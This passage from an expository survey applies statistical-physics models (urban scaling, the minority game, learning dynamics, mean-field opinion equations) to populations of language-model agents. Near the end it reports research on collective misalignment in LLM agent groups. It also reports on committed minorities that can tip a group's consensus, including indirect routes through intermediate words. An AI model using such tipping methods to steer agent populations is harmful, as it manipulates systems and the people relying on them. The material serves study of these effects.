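| Economic output, United States | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Roads, United States | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Income, United Kingdom | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| Theatres, European Union | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| AIDS cases, Brazil | 0.61 | 1.13 |

The American estimates hardly depend on the model, but in Brazil AIDS seems more common in large cities under some models and less common under others. Only 5 of the 75 combinations of model and data passed a test of fit, and none of those 5 used American data. When a model does not fit, its confidence interval is not a reliable test of whether the exponent a differs from 1.

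### Comparing cities or following one

Even a well-measured exponent may not predict what happens when a city grows. In *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (2017), Depersin and Barthelemy studied traffic delays in 101 American cities from 1982 to 2014. The pooled data suggested a nonlinear law, but individual cities followed various paths unrelated to it. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) adds that the delay depends on the date as well as the city's population, and possibly on the city's whole history.

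For example, suppose that each city's output stays exactly proportional to its population as it grows, but that, for historical reasons, cities ten times larger than others produce 41 per cent more per person. Comparing cities then gives a = 1.15, even though growth makes nobody more productive.

*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) shows that the exponent across cities equals the average exponent within cities plus terms that depend on how cities' circumstances vary with size. In each of 19 cities, built-up area grew roughly in proportion to population, at least for long periods, while the exponent across cities was between 0.5 and 0.7. Someone who used the exponent across cities to forecast one city's expansion would expect the city to become denser as it grew, but these cities generally did not.

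Their other main example is weaker. For wages in 363 American metropolitan areas, the exponent was about 1.13 across cities but averaged 4 to 5 within individual cities over time. But wages also rise over time for reasons unrelated to city size, as Bettencourt and others pointed out in 2020. If wages at a given city size rise by 4 per cent a year and a city's population grows by 1 per cent, the exponent within that city is about 1.13 + 4/1, or 5.1. The exponent can be arbitrarily large in a city that hardly grows.

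Researchers can remove the national trend before measuring growth within cities. Marquis and Barthelemy object that any agreement this produces with the exponent measured across cities is not intrinsic to the cities. But the adjustment seems reasonable, because a forecaster who wants to know the effect of size has to separate it from national growth somehow. In over 5,000 Brazilian cities, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the adjusted exponents for economic output clustered around the exponent measured across cities, but those for the length of water networks did not.

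Hong and colleagues scored how closely the adjusted exponents for employment matched those across cities, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and reported an average of about 0.7. This is weak evidence for faster-than-linear growth, because if the exponent across cities were 1.15, a city whose employment grew only in proportion to its population would score 0.87.

*Detectability limits of scaling laws* (Kirkley, 2026) provides a better test. For personal income in 381 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019, with national trends removed, the exponent was 1.071 ± 0.018 across cities and 1.013 ± 0.040 within cities over time. A city with twice the population of another has, on average, 5 per cent more income per person, but a city that doubles in population sees a rise of only about 1 per cent, which is compatible with zero. Productive people moving to large cities could explain the difference.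 The analysis assumes that income does not affect later population growth, which is doubtful if high incomes attract migrants.

Kirkley also calculated how much data such a test needs. Comparing cities at a single date cannot determine the exponent within cities, however many are compared, because an unknown constant for each city can offset any change in the exponent. Distinguishing two theories whose exponents differ by 0.05 takes about two decades of data on all 381 cities with the best possible method and nearly four decades with the usual one, while data on a single city would have to span centuries or millennia.

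As of 2026, there is good evidence that larger American cities have higher incomes per person, but only weak evidence that a city becomes richer per person by growing. The scaling law is useful for estimating the income of a typical city of a given size, though it is a poor guide to whether a particular city should grow.

### Sizes of firms and work within organizations

Firm sizes also follow a power law, but this one describes how common each size is. Robert Axtell found in 2001 that the share of firms with more than s employees falls roughly as 1/s, a pattern known as *Zipf's law*. *The Social Architecture of Capitalism* gives Axtell's exponent as 1.059, from about 5.5 million American firms. At that exponent, firms with over 1,000 employees are about 11 times rarer than firms with over 100. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (Santos and Cajueiro, 2024) found that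 the law fits Brazilian firms well in every year from 1996 to 2020, but that a lognormal distribution sometimes fits better.

The usual explanation for the power-law distribution of firm sizes is proportional growth, in which a firm's expected growth rate does not depend on its size. Suppose that firms start at the same size, grow at rate μ and close at rate h, while the number of new firms grows at rate d. A firm of age t then has a size proportional to e^(μt), and the number of firms of that age is proportional to e^(−(h+d)t). The share of firms larger than s therefore falls as s^(−(h+d)/μ).

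If firms grow by 6 per cent a year, 4 per cent of them close and the number of new firms grows by 2 per cent, the exponent of the firm-size distribution is 1. If 6 per cent close instead, it is 1.33. *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010) derives the general result, which allows for random growth and changes in the size of new firms. To explain why the rates should balance, it argues that the balance corresponds to the fastest growth an economy can sustain.

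Less is known about how work inside an organization changes with size. If each manager supervises ten people, N front-line workers need N/10 + N/100 + … ≈ N/9 managers, so management grows in proportion to the workforce, with an exponent of 1. Sharing services could lower the exponent, while extra coordination between departments could raise it. *The Scalability, Efficiency and Complexity of Universities and Colleges* (2019) treats teaching and research separately from administration and operations, and tests whether a university's strategy alters the exponents. If it does, a forecaster needs to know a university's strategy as well as its size.

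### Why a power law is weaker evidence than a universality class

Physicists put fluids and magnets in one class on more evidence than a straight line on logarithmic axes. Experimenters can tune a fluid towards or away from its critical point and see the power laws appear or fail where theory predicts, but researchers who study cities have no known control parameter to vary in this way. In the Ising class, ν and η also determine β, and curves from different systems collapse onto one another. The nearest equivalent for cities is the rule that two exponents add up to 2, which holds for economic output but fails for patents.

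City data usually cover only about a hundredfold range of population, which makes it hard to establish that the curve is a power law. As a city's population N rises from 100,000 to 1 million to 10 million, N^0.15 rises from 1 to 1.41 to 2.00 relative to its initial value. A logarithmic curve through the same end points gives 1.50 at 1 million, only 6 per cent higher. Cosma Shalizi argued in 2011 that other formulas fit the economic data as well as a power law does.

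Many different processes produce power laws. *Theory of Zipf's Law and of General Power Law Distributions* (2008) notes that Zipf's law describes cities, firms, links to websites and links between software packages, and explains it by proportional growth. *Greedy algorithms and Zipf laws* (2018) derives nearly the same distribution of firm sizes from a different mechanism. A power law in the activity of AI agents on an online platform would therefore be weak evidence that the agents share a universality class with these systems.

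Fluctuations in growth come closer to universality. In 1996 Michael Stanley and colleagues found that growth rates vary less among large firms than among small ones, but that this variation falls slowly with size. According to *Ivory Tower Universities and Competitive Business Firms*, the standard deviation of growth rates falls with size S as about S^(−1/6) for both firms and countries, and as S^(−1/4) for universities. If an organization consisted of many equal parts that grew independently, the standard deviation would fall as S^(−1/2). A firm 1,000 times larger than another therefore has growth fluctuations about 3 times smaller, whereas independent parts would make them about 32 times smaller.

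The same study tested a model of how organizations grow through their internal units, such as a firm's divisions or a university's schools. As the model predicts, the distributions of unit sizes for universities of different sizes collapsed onto one curve. But the model attributes the difference between the exponents 1/6 and 1/4 to variation in the typical sizes of organizations, which is greater for firms than for universities. Predicting the exponent for a new kind of organization would therefore require measuring that variation.

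## What changes when agents learn and act strategically

An atom follows the same rule at every temperature, but a firm, a trader or a voter may adopt a new rule because conditions have changed. Parameters fitted under the old conditions may then be wrong. Fixed differences between units, known as quenched disorder, are a milder problem because they need measuring only once.

### The Lucas critique

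The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave this objection its sharpest form. Economists at the time used equations of the type

next state = F(y, x, θ, e),

where y is the present state of the economy, x is policy, e is a random shock, and θ stands for parameters fitted to past data. To compare two policies, they changed x and left θ alone. But F and θ summarize people's decisions, and people decide partly by what they expect policy to be. A new policy therefore changes θ as well as x.

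One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Suppose that a machine costs 1 and loses 15 per cent of its value in a year, and that capital costs the firm 14 per cent a year. Using the machine for a year then costs

1.14 × (price now) − 0.85 × (expected price next year).

In the model, firms' demand for machines rises in proportion to any fall in this cost. The government can make a 10 per cent credit permanent, or it can offer the credit for one year at a time, with a 20 per cent chance of starting it after any year without one.

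| Situation | Price now | Expected price next year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, and none expected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.290 |
| Permanent credit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.261 |
| Occasional credit, in a year without it | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.307 |
| Occasional credit, in a year with it | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.176 |

The permanent credit lowers the cost by 0.029. The occasional credit lowers it by 0.131 when it starts, or 4.5 times as much, because firms wait for it and then hurry to buy before it ends. An economist who treated every credit as permanent would predict less than a quarter of the true effect. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and expected a more realistic delay to reduce the ratio somewhat.

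He also conceded a good deal. Short-term forecasts usually suffer little, and if the government follows a stable rule that firms understand, economists can estimate how θ depends on that rule. In the example, the ratio of 4.5 comes from the formula

(1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)) / (r + d),

where r is the cost of capital, d is the yearly loss of value, q is the chance that a credit starts and p is the chance that it continues for another year. The response to a credit has changed, but two more parameters are enough to predict the change. The critique therefore shows that one can't hold fitted parameters fixed when policy changes. It doesn't show that adaptive agents need a long description.

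### The minority game

Physicists have studied adaptation in models simple enough to solve. The best known is the minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997. Cavagna, in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1999), gives the rules:

1. In each round, N agents choose between two rooms, and those in the less crowded room win.
2. Every agent knows which room won in each of the last m rounds, so there are 2^m possible histories.
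3. A strategy is a table that names a room for each history. Each agent draws a few strategies at random (two in the cases below) and keeps them forever.
4. After each round, every strategy that named the winning room gains a point, whether or not its owner used it.
5. Each agent uses whichever of its strategies has the most points.

No strategy can stay successful if most agents adopt it. The main measure of how well the population does is σ², the variance of the number of agents in one room. If σ² is small, the two rooms hold nearly equal numbers and almost half of the agents win. If all N agents chose at random, σ² would be N/4.

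In simulations with different memories and population sizes, σ²/N depended almost entirely on a single ratio,

α = 2^m/N,

the number of distinguishable histories per agent. For 101 agents, it takes these values:

| Rounds remembered, m | Histories | α | Collective behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | Agents crowd together, and σ² exceeds the random value |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | Close to the transition, with σ² well below the random value |
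| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | Nearly the same as random choice |

The equations in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* (Challet and Marsili, 2000) put the transition at α ≈ 0.34 in a very large population. They also imply that σ² there is only about 11 per cent of the value it would have if everyone chose at random. For 101 agents, this would mean about 49 of a possible 50 winners in a typical round, compared with 46 or 47 under random choice. A group this small will not match the theory exactly.

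*Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) explains the transition by counting equations and variables. The winner is unpredictable only if the agents' average choices cancel after every history, which gives one equation per history. Some agents settle permanently on one strategy, and each agent that still switches contributes one variable. At the transition, the number of agents still switching equals the number of histories. If α, the ratio of histories to agents, is 0.34 there, about two thirds of the agents have stopped switching.

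Above the transition, too few agents are switching strategies to satisfy every equation, so some histories are followed by a predictable winner. Below it, more than enough agents are switching, and they herd. Suppose room A wins after a certain history. Strategies that name A after that history gain a point, so more agents choose A the next time it occurs, and A becomes the crowded room. In this phase σ² grows as N² instead of N. *Physics and Complexity* (2012) adds that the outcome below the transition depends on the strategies' starting scores, so a forecaster needs to know those as well as α.

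A simple description of this game therefore still holds when agents adapt, and it makes useful predictions. With six rounds of memory, 101 agents have an α of 0.63 and coordinate fairly well. If the population grows to 404 while its memory stays the same, α falls to 0.16 and the agents herd. They would need two more rounds of memory to bring α back to 0.63. *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents* argues that physicists' methods work so well here because agents who each pursue their own gain jointly minimize one global function, much as a physical system minimizes its energy.

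### True and invented histories

Cavagna then replaced the true history with a random one. In each round, the computer invented a string of m past winners and showed it to every agent. With 101 agents, σ² was the same as before for every value of m, including the range where agents did better than random choice. But when each agent received a different invented history, coordination disappeared and the results matched random choice. The agents could therefore coordinate using false information about the past, but they all had to receive the same information.

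This finding suggests that the feedback from past outcomes to present choices is an irrelevant detail, but later work found exceptions on both sides of the transition. Challet and Marsili found that true and random histories give different results above the transition. In that region, some histories have a predictable winner, so some true histories occur more often than others. This reduces the effective number of histories, and the population behaves roughly as if α were smaller.

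Below the transition, the difference appeared only in much larger populations. Ho, Man and colleagues simulated up to 3,232 agents in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*. For α below about 0.2, σ²/N was higher with true histories than with random ones. With true histories it also rose with N at fixed α, whereas with random histories it depended on α alone. They attribute this to a cycle in the true game, in which each history tends to occur twice in every 2^(m+1) rounds, followed once by a win for one room and once by a win for the other. All strategies then have nearly equal scores again, and the game in effect restarts. Random histories have no such cycle, so scores drift apart and agents stick to their strategies for longer.

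With 101 agents, the variation between runs had hidden this effect. A theoretical calculation by Ton Coolen in 2005 also found that true and random histories were equivalent below the transition. The group that ran the larger simulations used them to dispute his result in *Comment on 'Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories'*.

### When learning fails to settle

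Agents in the minority game can only switch between strategies they received at the start. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, let players learn more freely. Two players each choose among 50 moves, and the payoffs for each pair of moves are random but stay fixed throughout the game. Each player keeps a score for each move. At every step, the player reduces the old score by a fixed fraction, the rate of forgetting, and adds the average payoff the move would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves. Players are more likely to choose moves with higher scores, and a parameter called the intensity of choice sets how strongly they favour them.

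Two numbers largely determine how the players' strategies change. The first is Γ, the correlation between the players' payoffs, which is −1 if one player's gain is always the other's loss and 0 if their payoffs are unrelated. The second, λ, is the rate of forgetting divided by the intensity of choice. Strategies converge if Γ is near −1 and players forget quickly, but they cycle or change chaotically forever if Γ is near 0 and memories are long. In the most chaotic cases, a move can have a probability as low as 10^−72 for a long time and then suddenly be played often. Payoffs alternate between calm and turbulent periods, like returns in financial markets.

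Galla and Farmer compared their parameters with values fitted to experiments on people. The fitted values suggested a λ of about 0.03, which would put many games in or near the chaotic region. But the experiments used games with few moves, and the values varied greatly between games.

A game with many players and only two actions is easier to analyse. Jérôme Garnier-Brun, Michael Benzaquen and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud introduced one in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (2023). Each player meets every other player in a separate two-player game but has to use the same action in all of them. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, derive when learning settles. Let m_i be the probability that player i chooses the first action minus the probability of the second. If nobody has a built-in preference, then close to an even mix

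dm_i/dt ≈ Σ A_ij m_j − 2λm_i,

where A_ij measures how much player i gains by matching player j. The A_ij are random, with a standard deviation of σ/√N, and Γ is now the correlation between A_ij and A_ji. A standard result on random matrices is that the fastest-growing pattern in the first term grows at a rate of (1 + Γ)σ. Forgetting damps every pattern at a rate of 2λ, so learning settles if

λ > (1 + Γ)σ/2.

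With Γ = −0.5 and σ = 1, the threshold for λ is 0.25. In simulations of 100 players, learning settled into a state where everyone chose at random when λ was 0.3, but kept fluctuating when λ was 0.1. If Γ is positive, slow forgetting usually leads to one of many stable states, depending on the starting point.

Built-in preferences make learning more stable. When Chan and Galla gave each player a random bias of moderate size, the population settled at λ = 0.2, below the stability threshold for unbiased players. Each player then mostly used its preferred action and responded less to the others. In a very large population, stability depended only on the typical size of the biases, not on correlations between players' biases.

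Learning is generally less likely to converge when there are more players. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extended the two-player analysis to games in which a payoff depends on the moves of all players at once, and found that the range of parameters for which learning converges shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. The two-action game keeps a stable range because the payoffs for each pair of players shrink as the population grows. If those payoffs stayed constant, σ would grow as √N, and a population 100 times larger would need a λ ten times higher for learning to converge.

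With these results, a forecaster can use a few parameters to predict whether a population will settle, even when nobody can predict its next move. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that a fixed set of interactions can produce seemingly endless change. This change can include very long periods in which nothing appears to happen, so observing a long calm does not show that the agents have finished learning.

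It is an open question how often real economies behave like this. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, argues that we should not expect large populations of adapting agents to reach equilibrium, but acknowledges that there is "no smoking gun", meaning that data have not clearly confirmed any precise prediction of such models.

### Three effects of adaptation

Adaptation can affect a coarse description in three ways, and they differ in how much of the description survives.

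| Effect of adaptation | What an observer would find | Universality class |
|---|---|---|
| It changes the values of parameters | New data fall on the old scaling curve once one refits the parameters | Same |
| It drives the population towards or away from a critical point | The old curve still holds, but the control parameter drifts, and may return to its old value after a disturbance | Same |
| It adds a new relevant variable | No refitting restores the old curve, and the mismatch persists or grows in larger populations | Different |

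The tax credit is an example of changed parameters. The effect of true histories above the transition in the minority game is roughly another, since it resembles a reduction in α. In both cases, a forecaster has to remeasure the parameters but can keep the rest of the description.

In the minority game, a population could also drive itself to a critical point if outsiders join whenever the winning room is predictable and agents leave when it is not. With 64 histories, the population would grow or shrink towards about 190 agents, where α is 0.34. Bouchaud discusses this kind of process under the name *self-organized criticality*. One could test for it by adding 50 agents and seeing whether the number falls back to about 190. By contrast, if agents in a mean-field population learn to discount the majority's opinion, the majority force b may fall below 1, and the majority then disappears.

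A description needs another variable when its existing ones no longer determine what happens next. One can test this in the minority game by doubling both the number of agents and the number of histories, which leaves their ratio, α, unchanged. With random histories σ²/N stays the same, but with true histories and α below 0.2 it rises, so α alone doesn't determine it. This doesn't prove that the game's critical exponents change, because the rise appears well below the transition. Inertia in midge swarms is a clearer case, since in theory it changes the exponent for relaxation times.

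The same approach works for populations that choose between two options. If incentives change and the majority falls, an experimenter can estimate b again from individual agents' choices. If b has fallen from 1.5 to 1.2, the mean-field equation predicts that the majority will fall from 0.86 to 0.66. If the observed fall matches, the change in b explains the whole effect. But suppose that two populations have the same b, bias and majority but reached that majority from different directions. If the majority then rises in one and falls in the other because of that difference, the agents must be responding to something besides the present majority, such as its recent trend.

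Even then, the extra variable may be irrelevant. A memory of ten rounds has little influence on fluctuations that last for thousands, so its effect should fade close to a critical point. A memory that lasts as long as the fluctuations can change the universality class. So can a control parameter that agents adjust as fast as the majority changes, because it then becomes a variable itself.

### Agents that invent new actions

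The strongest remaining argument against prediction is that agents can do things that were not possible before. None of the models above includes this. The minority game with five rounds of memory has 2^32 possible strategies, about 4.3 billion, but players using any of them still choose between the same two rooms. Chan and Galla also studied a version in which some players can abstain, but that option was available from the start.

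In a two-player game with 50 moves each, one new move per player adds 101 entries to each player's table of payoffs, and no past record contains any of them. Because the outcome depends mainly on Γ and λ, this would hardly matter if the new payoffs came from the same distribution as the old ones. But people usually adopt an invention because it works better than what they did before, so its payoffs are not a random draw. A single move that beats all the others could stabilize a chaotic game or destabilize a stable one. Bouchaud lists radical innovation among the reasons an economy may never stay the same long enough for people to learn its equilibrium.

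A new behaviour disturbs a forecast less if it acts through quantities the model already includes. Traders using a new strategy still have to buy and sell, so they affect prices through the same kinds of orders as traders using older strategies. A secret agreement between traders to stay out of the market would not appear among those orders, and a model fitted to them would have no parameter for it.

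## Predicting populations of language-model agents from a few fitted parameters

A language-model agent chooses each action by querying a large language model, so it could in principle do something new at every step. But if a task allows only two answers, an experimenter can measure how an agent responds to other agents and use this to predict what a group will do. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia did this for ten models in *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies* (2024). *Science Advances* published a revised version in 2026.

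### The majority force of a language model

Each simulation starts with a group evenly split between two opinions, "k" and "z". The program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent at random.
2. It shows the agent a list of all the other agents, which the prompt calls "all your friends", with a random name and the current opinion of each.
3. It asks the agent which opinion it wants to support. The prompt does not tell the agent to agree with anyone, and the agent has no memory of earlier rounds.
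4. It records the answer as the agent's new opinion.

Models often prefer one label to the other, so the program also swaps the two labels at random. This removes a mild preference between meaningless letters, but not models' strong preference for "yes" over "no".

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured the chance P that an agent supports an opinion when the majority for it is m, and fitted

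P(m) = ½[tanh(bm) + 1].

This is the mean-field rule from the first section, with b as the majority force. Each model has its own b, but the curves of P against bm coincide for all the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities. In AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo says that all the models followed the law, which overlooks this exception.

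The collapse is weaker evidence than one in data from fluids or magnets. Swapping the labels makes the curve symmetric however the model behaves, and many symmetric S-shaped curves look alike once stretched to the same slope. The mean-field form also partly results from the design, since every agent sees the whole population.

The fitted b depends on both the model and the prompt. Of five similar prompts, two produced a very different curve for Llama 3 70B, and one produced a somewhat different curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the ten models, b had a correlation of 0.75 with the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding. Its correlation with the amount of text a model can process at once was only 0.49, which could be due to chance.

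### How large a group can agree

For most models, b falls as the group grows. Whether the group can still become unanimous depends on how many dissenters it has in its steady state. When b is well above 1, the equation m = tanh(bm) gives m ≈ 1 − 2e^(−2b), so a share e^(−2b) of the agents dissent at any time. In a group of N that is Ne^(−2b) agents, which equals one when

b = (ln N)/2.

When b is above this value, ordinary fluctuations soon bring the last dissenter into agreement. Below it, the group becomes unanimous only after a rare fluctuation, and the waiting time grows exponentially with N. A group of 30 therefore needs a b of about 1.7 to reach unanimity quickly, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5.

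By this criterion, the largest group that can agree has about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo and colleagues found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the sizes they tested. They compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is loose because people in informal groups don't receive a list of everyone's opinions.

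All ten models date from 2023 or 2024. Itkin used the same prompt in 2026 on six models, some of them newer.

| Model | b as the group grows | Size at which b falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Stays at the top of the measurable range | None |
| GLM-5.2 | Stays at the top of the measurable range | None |
| DeepSeek-chat | Stays near 1.9 | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Falls slowly | About 1,600 |
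| Llama 3.3 70B | Falls | About 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | Falls | About 900 |

The two sets of limits are not directly comparable because they use different thresholds for b. Itkin requires b to exceed 1, which is enough for a lasting majority, while De Marzo and colleagues require it to exceed (ln N)/2, which is enough for unanimity. (An early version of their preprint also used 1, and put the limit for Llama 3 70B at about 50 agents.) With a b of 1.9, a DeepSeek population of any size would hold a majority of about 97 to 3, so Itkin reports no limit. Under the unanimity threshold, the limit would be about 45 agents, where (ln N)/2 reaches 1.9. A group of that size would be unanimous about 30 per cent of the time. A group of 1,000 would have about 27 dissenters, and the chance of finding none at a given moment would be below one in a billion.

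These figures assume that the tanh curve holds for large majorities as well as small ones. Itkin reports that agents always joined a majority of 75 to 25, whatever the size of the group, while the curve gives a probability of only 87 per cent for b = 1.9 and 73 per cent for b = 1. If agents do always join such a majority, a large DeepSeek group could become unanimous. A group with b below 1 could also keep an existing consensus, and the critical size would apply only to groups that start nearly evenly divided.

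### Why the majority force falls

Itkin attributes the fall in b to the difficulty of reading a long list. When he added the number of supporters of each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's b no longer fell with group size, and its critical size disappeared. DeepSeek's b, which had not fallen before, did not change.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-4o can read the list well enough. De Marzo and colleagues gave models lists of k's and z's, in which neither letter made up more than 60 per cent, and asked for the more frequent letter. GPT-4o was right 82.5 per cent of the time with 51 letters and 76 per cent with 501. An agent that joined the majority that often would have a b of roughly 6.5 in a group of 501, about twice what unanimity requires. GPT-3.5 Turbo did even better on the longest lists, although it could not follow a majority in a group of 20. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the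 limit comes from the social wording of the prompt.

Itkin's own control experiment supports the same conclusion. When he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, b did not fall with group size, even though the model had to read the same list. Most likely, GPT-4o can find the majority but doesn't do so carefully when asked which opinion to support, and the tally makes up for this. Whatever the explanation, the critical size isn't a fixed property of the model, because adding one sentence to the prompt can remove it.

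### When one average is enough

Itkin proposes a general method for predicting how large populations of language-model agents behave, using little computation. One collects a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from a language model and fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to them. This formula, which Itkin calls a *surrogate*, then replaces the model in simulations of populations of any size. The simplest version treats the population as copies of one average agent, and its accuracy depends on what the agents see.

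Suppose each agent slightly misreads a signal such as the inflation rate, and this typically shifts its response by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the mean response of N agents is 10/√N points. If the population consists of five equal communities whose members share the same error, there are only five independent errors to average.

| What agents see | Error with 100 agents | Error with 10,000 agents |
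|---|---|---|
| The signal with an independent error for each agent | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| The signal with one error for each of five communities | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |

If all agents see exactly the same signal, the only error comes from chance in individual choices, and it also falls as N^(−1/2). If agents see only their neighbours, the error depends on the pattern of links and need not shrink as the population grows, as in the debates among language models mentioned earlier.

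Independent errors average out completely only if the response is close to a straight line. Suppose that, at the true value of the signal, nearly all agents choose to work. Overestimating the signal can hardly raise that share, but underestimating it can lower the share a good deal, so the average response is below the response to the average signal. Adding agents does not reduce this difference, which is about ½A″(g)s², where A(g) is the response to a signal g, A″ measures its curvature, and s is the standard deviation of the errors.

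Itkin wrote down predictions for several cases before testing them. On contact networks that he had not used to develop the method, all three predictions held. He then used decisions by DeepSeek in *EconAgent*, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. For spending, all five predictions held. For work, two of the five failed:

- With independent errors, the surrogate's error stayed at 0.018 instead of shrinking as the population grew.
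- With shared errors, raising the number of communities from 5 to 80 reduced the surrogate's error by a factor of 1.93 instead of 4.

Itkin later traced both failures to the strong curvature of the fitted response to work. The formula gives an error of 0.018 and a factor of about 2.0 without further fitting. He also repeated the test on 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. In 12 of them, a common signal averaged out, signals shared within communities left a lasting error, and modelling each community separately removed most of that error. The exception was GPT-4o mini, for which modelling the communities helped less than he had required.

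Itkin stored the predictions for these tests in his own repository together with the results, so nobody else can confirm that the predictions came first. The test populations also consisted of fitted formulas rather than live language models, so the tests support the argument about averaging but do not show that a formula captures how a language model behaves over a long interaction.

A comparison with EconAgent's published results comes closer to testing that. EconAgent reports a correlation of −0.92 between unemployment and output, but this is useless as a test because households that decide at random whether to work produce a correlation of −1.00. The published correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and inflation does depend on what households decide. Surrogates fitted to DeepSeek gave −0.73 when the model reasoned before answering and −0.43 when it didn't, and related models gave values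 as strong as −0.84. The surrogates reproduced the sign of the correlation, but its size depended on the model and the prompt.

### Conventions and group size

Agents in real systems often interact in pairs and never see the whole population. In 2025 Ashery and colleagues tested this case with the naming game, in which agents try to use the same word as their partner. Groups of language-model agents settled on a common word, and sometimes favoured one word even though individual agents had no preference.

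In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how this group preference changes with group size. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the prompt does not mention a larger population. To simulate large groups, the researchers extracted the probability that a model would choose each word given each possible memory, and drew the agents' choices from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched smaller experiments that queried the models directly.

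They tested 11 pairs of words, mostly with social meanings, on four models. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. With "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

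The group preference also grew with size until the outcome was certain. For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", single agents had no preference, but the chance that a group settled on "African" rose as follows:

| Agents in the group | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "African" | 60% | 72% | 98% | 100% |

In a small group, whichever word gets an early lead by chance fills most memories and wins. In a large group, these chance leads are too small to matter, and the agents' average responses determine the group's path. That path depends on how a model responds to memories that contain both words, which cannot be inferred from its first choice. A group can therefore settle on the word that its agents would be less likely to choose alone. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

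The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varied from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test on a group of 20 may therefore not show what a group of 2,000 will do. Once a group is large enough, a mean-field equation for the share of agents with each memory predicts the result. For two pairs of words, it also explains why large Llama groups never agreed, since neither consensus was fully stable.

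This description is coarse because it does not track individual agents, but it still has many parameters. With two words and five remembered encounters, there are 1,365 possible memories, and the equation needs a probability for each one, for every model and pair of words. The method used on sloppy models could show whether a few combinations of these probabilities are enough to predict the population's behaviour.

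### Committed minorities

In an unbiased population that follows the mean-field equation, b alone determines what share of agents must be stubborn to overturn a consensus. The share is about 16 per cent if b is 2 and about 24 per cent if b is 3, and it is the same in both directions.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the share of committed agents needed to replace an established word in naming games where agents remember three encounters. As the population grew, this share rose for some pairs of words and fell for others, then settled at the value that a mean-field model predicts. But it depended strongly on which word was established. In a population of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3 per cent could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. Agents abandoned some established words even without a committed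 minority, and kept others however many committed agents there were.

Adding a shared bias h to the mean-field equation can produce such asymmetry. With b = 5 and h = 2.75, the equation gives thresholds of 3 and 63 per cent. This match is not evidence for the equation, because two parameters were fitted to two numbers. A bias that strong would also make a single agent choose the favoured word 99.6 per cent of the time, whereas in the earlier study strong group preferences arose from neutral agents. A proper test would give each model one value of b and each of the eight words one level of attractiveness, and try to predict all 56 thresholds. Some predictions would fail, because for certain pairs in Llama populations neither word could hold a stable consensus, which the equation rules out when b exceeds 1.

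The thresholds also allow indirect attacks. A committed group may find it easier to move a population first to an intermediate word and then to its real target, but fewer than 10 per cent of routes through one intermediate word reduced the total share of committed agents needed. Making a third word available without promoting it helped more often, in 15 to 40 per cent of cases.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a follow-up to the majority-force experiments, examines shared bias. According to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, the study tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about topics such as environmental policy, and found that both the majority and the model's own preference influence each choice. Groups of 50 often spent a long time holding an opinion that their members disfavoured.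 A few stubborn agents could also push a group into adopting such an opinion, and the group kept it after they had gone.

In the mean-field equation with b = 3, an established majority can survive a shared bias against it of up to 1.30. A bias of that size would lead an agent without social influence to choose the other opinion 93 per cent of the time. Someone who tested agents one at a time would then expect the population to almost certainly favour that opinion, even though the population could hold the original one indefinitely.

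## Do language-model populations belong to known universality classes?

The mean-field equation can describe a group of language-model agents that all see the same tally. One can test whether a population also belongs to a universality class by placing agents on a lattice, varying their noise, and measuring how their fluctuations grow with the size of the lattice.

### Agents on a square lattice

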